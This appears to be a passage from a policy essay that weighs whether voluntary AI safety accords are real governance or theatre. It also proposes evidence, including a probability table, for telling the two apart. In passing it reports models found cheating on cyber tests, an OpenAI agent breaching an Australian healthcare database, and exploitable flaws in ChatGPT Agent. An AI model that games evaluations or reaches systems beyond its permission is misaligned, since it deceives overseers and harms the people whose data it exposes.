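House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the signing of the accord, but no legislature has voted on any of the main agreements between developers and governments. An accord can avoid the amendments and recorded votes that normally force a bill's supporters to defend its details.

People affected by AI have little part in the talks, although four civil society groups were on the first list for the Paris Call. The imbalance begins well before an agreement is signed. Wei and colleagues cite findings that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry.

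*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology companies promote their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to adopt them. An external auditor and a board safety committee are a minor expense for Google but could be a serious one for a company with 30 employees. The accord does not apply to such a company, so the risk is that Congress copies its terms into law without exempting small developers.

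There is reason to doubt that the companies aim to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that would do so. Only three of the 17 interviews discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. In one, an economist argued that such barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

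Most countries are also missing from the lists. Even the longer list for the Paris Call has only nine governments, while the United Nations has 193 member states. Australia is on neither list, although an OpenAI agent breached an Australian healthcare database.

The absence of these groups removes the people with the most reason to demand proof. An administration facing an election wants a reassuring announcement and the companies want credit for signing, so neither gains much by insisting that outsiders be able to check the results. Still, the absence of these groups does not prove that an agreement is theatre, since specialists often negotiate technical standards without the public.

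### The defenders' case

Defenders can accept most of these facts and still argue that the agreements are worth having, because a government that legislates before it understands a technology may write the wrong rules. California's law, for example, did not cover the attack on Hugging Face because nobody was injured. Access to models helps officials learn what a rule should cover. Few legislators would have thought to deal with models that cheat on cyber tests before UK AISI found them doing it. This is a good reason for testing agreements but a poor one for the accord, which gives the government no access.

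A law could also serve private interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from AI companies and many others whose business AI threatens, including lawyers, healthcare providers and the media. They might persuade it to block useful products. Critics can reply that a regulator normally has to publish its rules, consider comments and defend its decisions in court. These duties do not prevent capture, but they make it easier to detect than in a private negotiation.

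Promises can also become real obligations through repetition. Meyer and Rowan offer some support for this, although critics of the agreements use their theory more often. They observe that courts help enforce the structures society expects through their ideas of negligence and prudence, and having an external safety auditor could become one of those expectations. California's legislators have already turned voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty. The danger is that an ineffective practice becomes standard, as outside certification did in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

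A public promise also gives employees and journalists something specific to cite. An engineer who objects to a rushed release can point to a document the chief executive signed, which is safer than relying on personal judgement. British parliamentarians cited the Seoul commitments against Google DeepMind. A promise is less useful for this purpose if its wording is vague.

Secrecy is useful when testers find something dangerous. If CAISI had published the flaws in ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed them, attackers could have taken over users' sessions. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is hiding a dangerous detail or its own failure to act. The intelligence committees of Congress already receive secret briefings on programmes that the public cannot know about. They could also receive the full results of model tests, while the public version left out anything useful to an attacker.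 People who defend the agreements by citing the need for secrecy should support this arrangement, since it protects the information without requiring everyone to trust the companies.

### What would tell theatre from governance?

An observation helps settle the dispute only if the two sides expect different things. Many events that will make news do not meet this condition.

| Observation | Expected if the agreement governs | Expected if it is theatre |
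|---|---|---|
| Each company hires an auditor on time | Yes | Yes, since hiring one is cheap |
| A company delays a finished model at serious cost because of the agreement | Occasionally, with records that show the reason | Never, unless the company faces legal pressure |
| A government publishes an adverse finding against a signatory's wishes | Sometimes, including about companies in its own country | Only about foreign companies or flaws already fixed |
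| A signatory loses its place after breaking a promise | Rarely, and after a warning | Never |
| The parties revise the terms | The terms become more precise | The terms become vaguer when a promise starts to be expensive |

Some invented probabilities illustrate how much these observations differ in value as evidence. Suppose governance and theatre start out equally likely. If punctual hiring has a 90% chance under governance and an 80% chance under theatre, seeing it raises the probability of governance only from 50% to 53%. If a published finding against a signatory's wishes has a 30% chance in a given year under governance and a 3% chance under theatre, one such finding raises the probability of governance from 50% to 91%.

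A year without such a finding lowers it only slightly, to 42%. Three such years would lower it to 27%, assuming the same chances each year. One such year therefore does not prove the critics right, but defenders cannot keep asking for patience indefinitely.

A costly delay to a model's release would be the most persuasive evidence that an agreement affects what a developer does, but it is also the easiest to misread, since the cause could be a bug or fear of export controls. Good evidence that the agreement caused the delay would include internal records showing that executives wanted to release the model, that a test under the agreement changed their decision, and that no official had threatened them. Such records could come out in a lawsuit or through a former employee.

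It is harder for defenders to show that developers are excluded for breaking their promises, because organizers want as many signatures as possible. No developer appears to have lost its place in any of the main agreements. Mistral had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul when France accepted it as a signatory of the Paris Call. Critics would expect this, but defenders could answer that keeping a company in the talks is better than expelling it. They would then need to name some other consequence for breaking a promise.

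Adverse findings are useful evidence only if testers are free to publish them. CAISI's public reporting stopped in 2026, so its silence about American models is weak evidence for either side. The British institute still publishes and has reported unflattering results about leading American models, including the cheating. It has yet to publicly release a finding that a developer tried to keep private.
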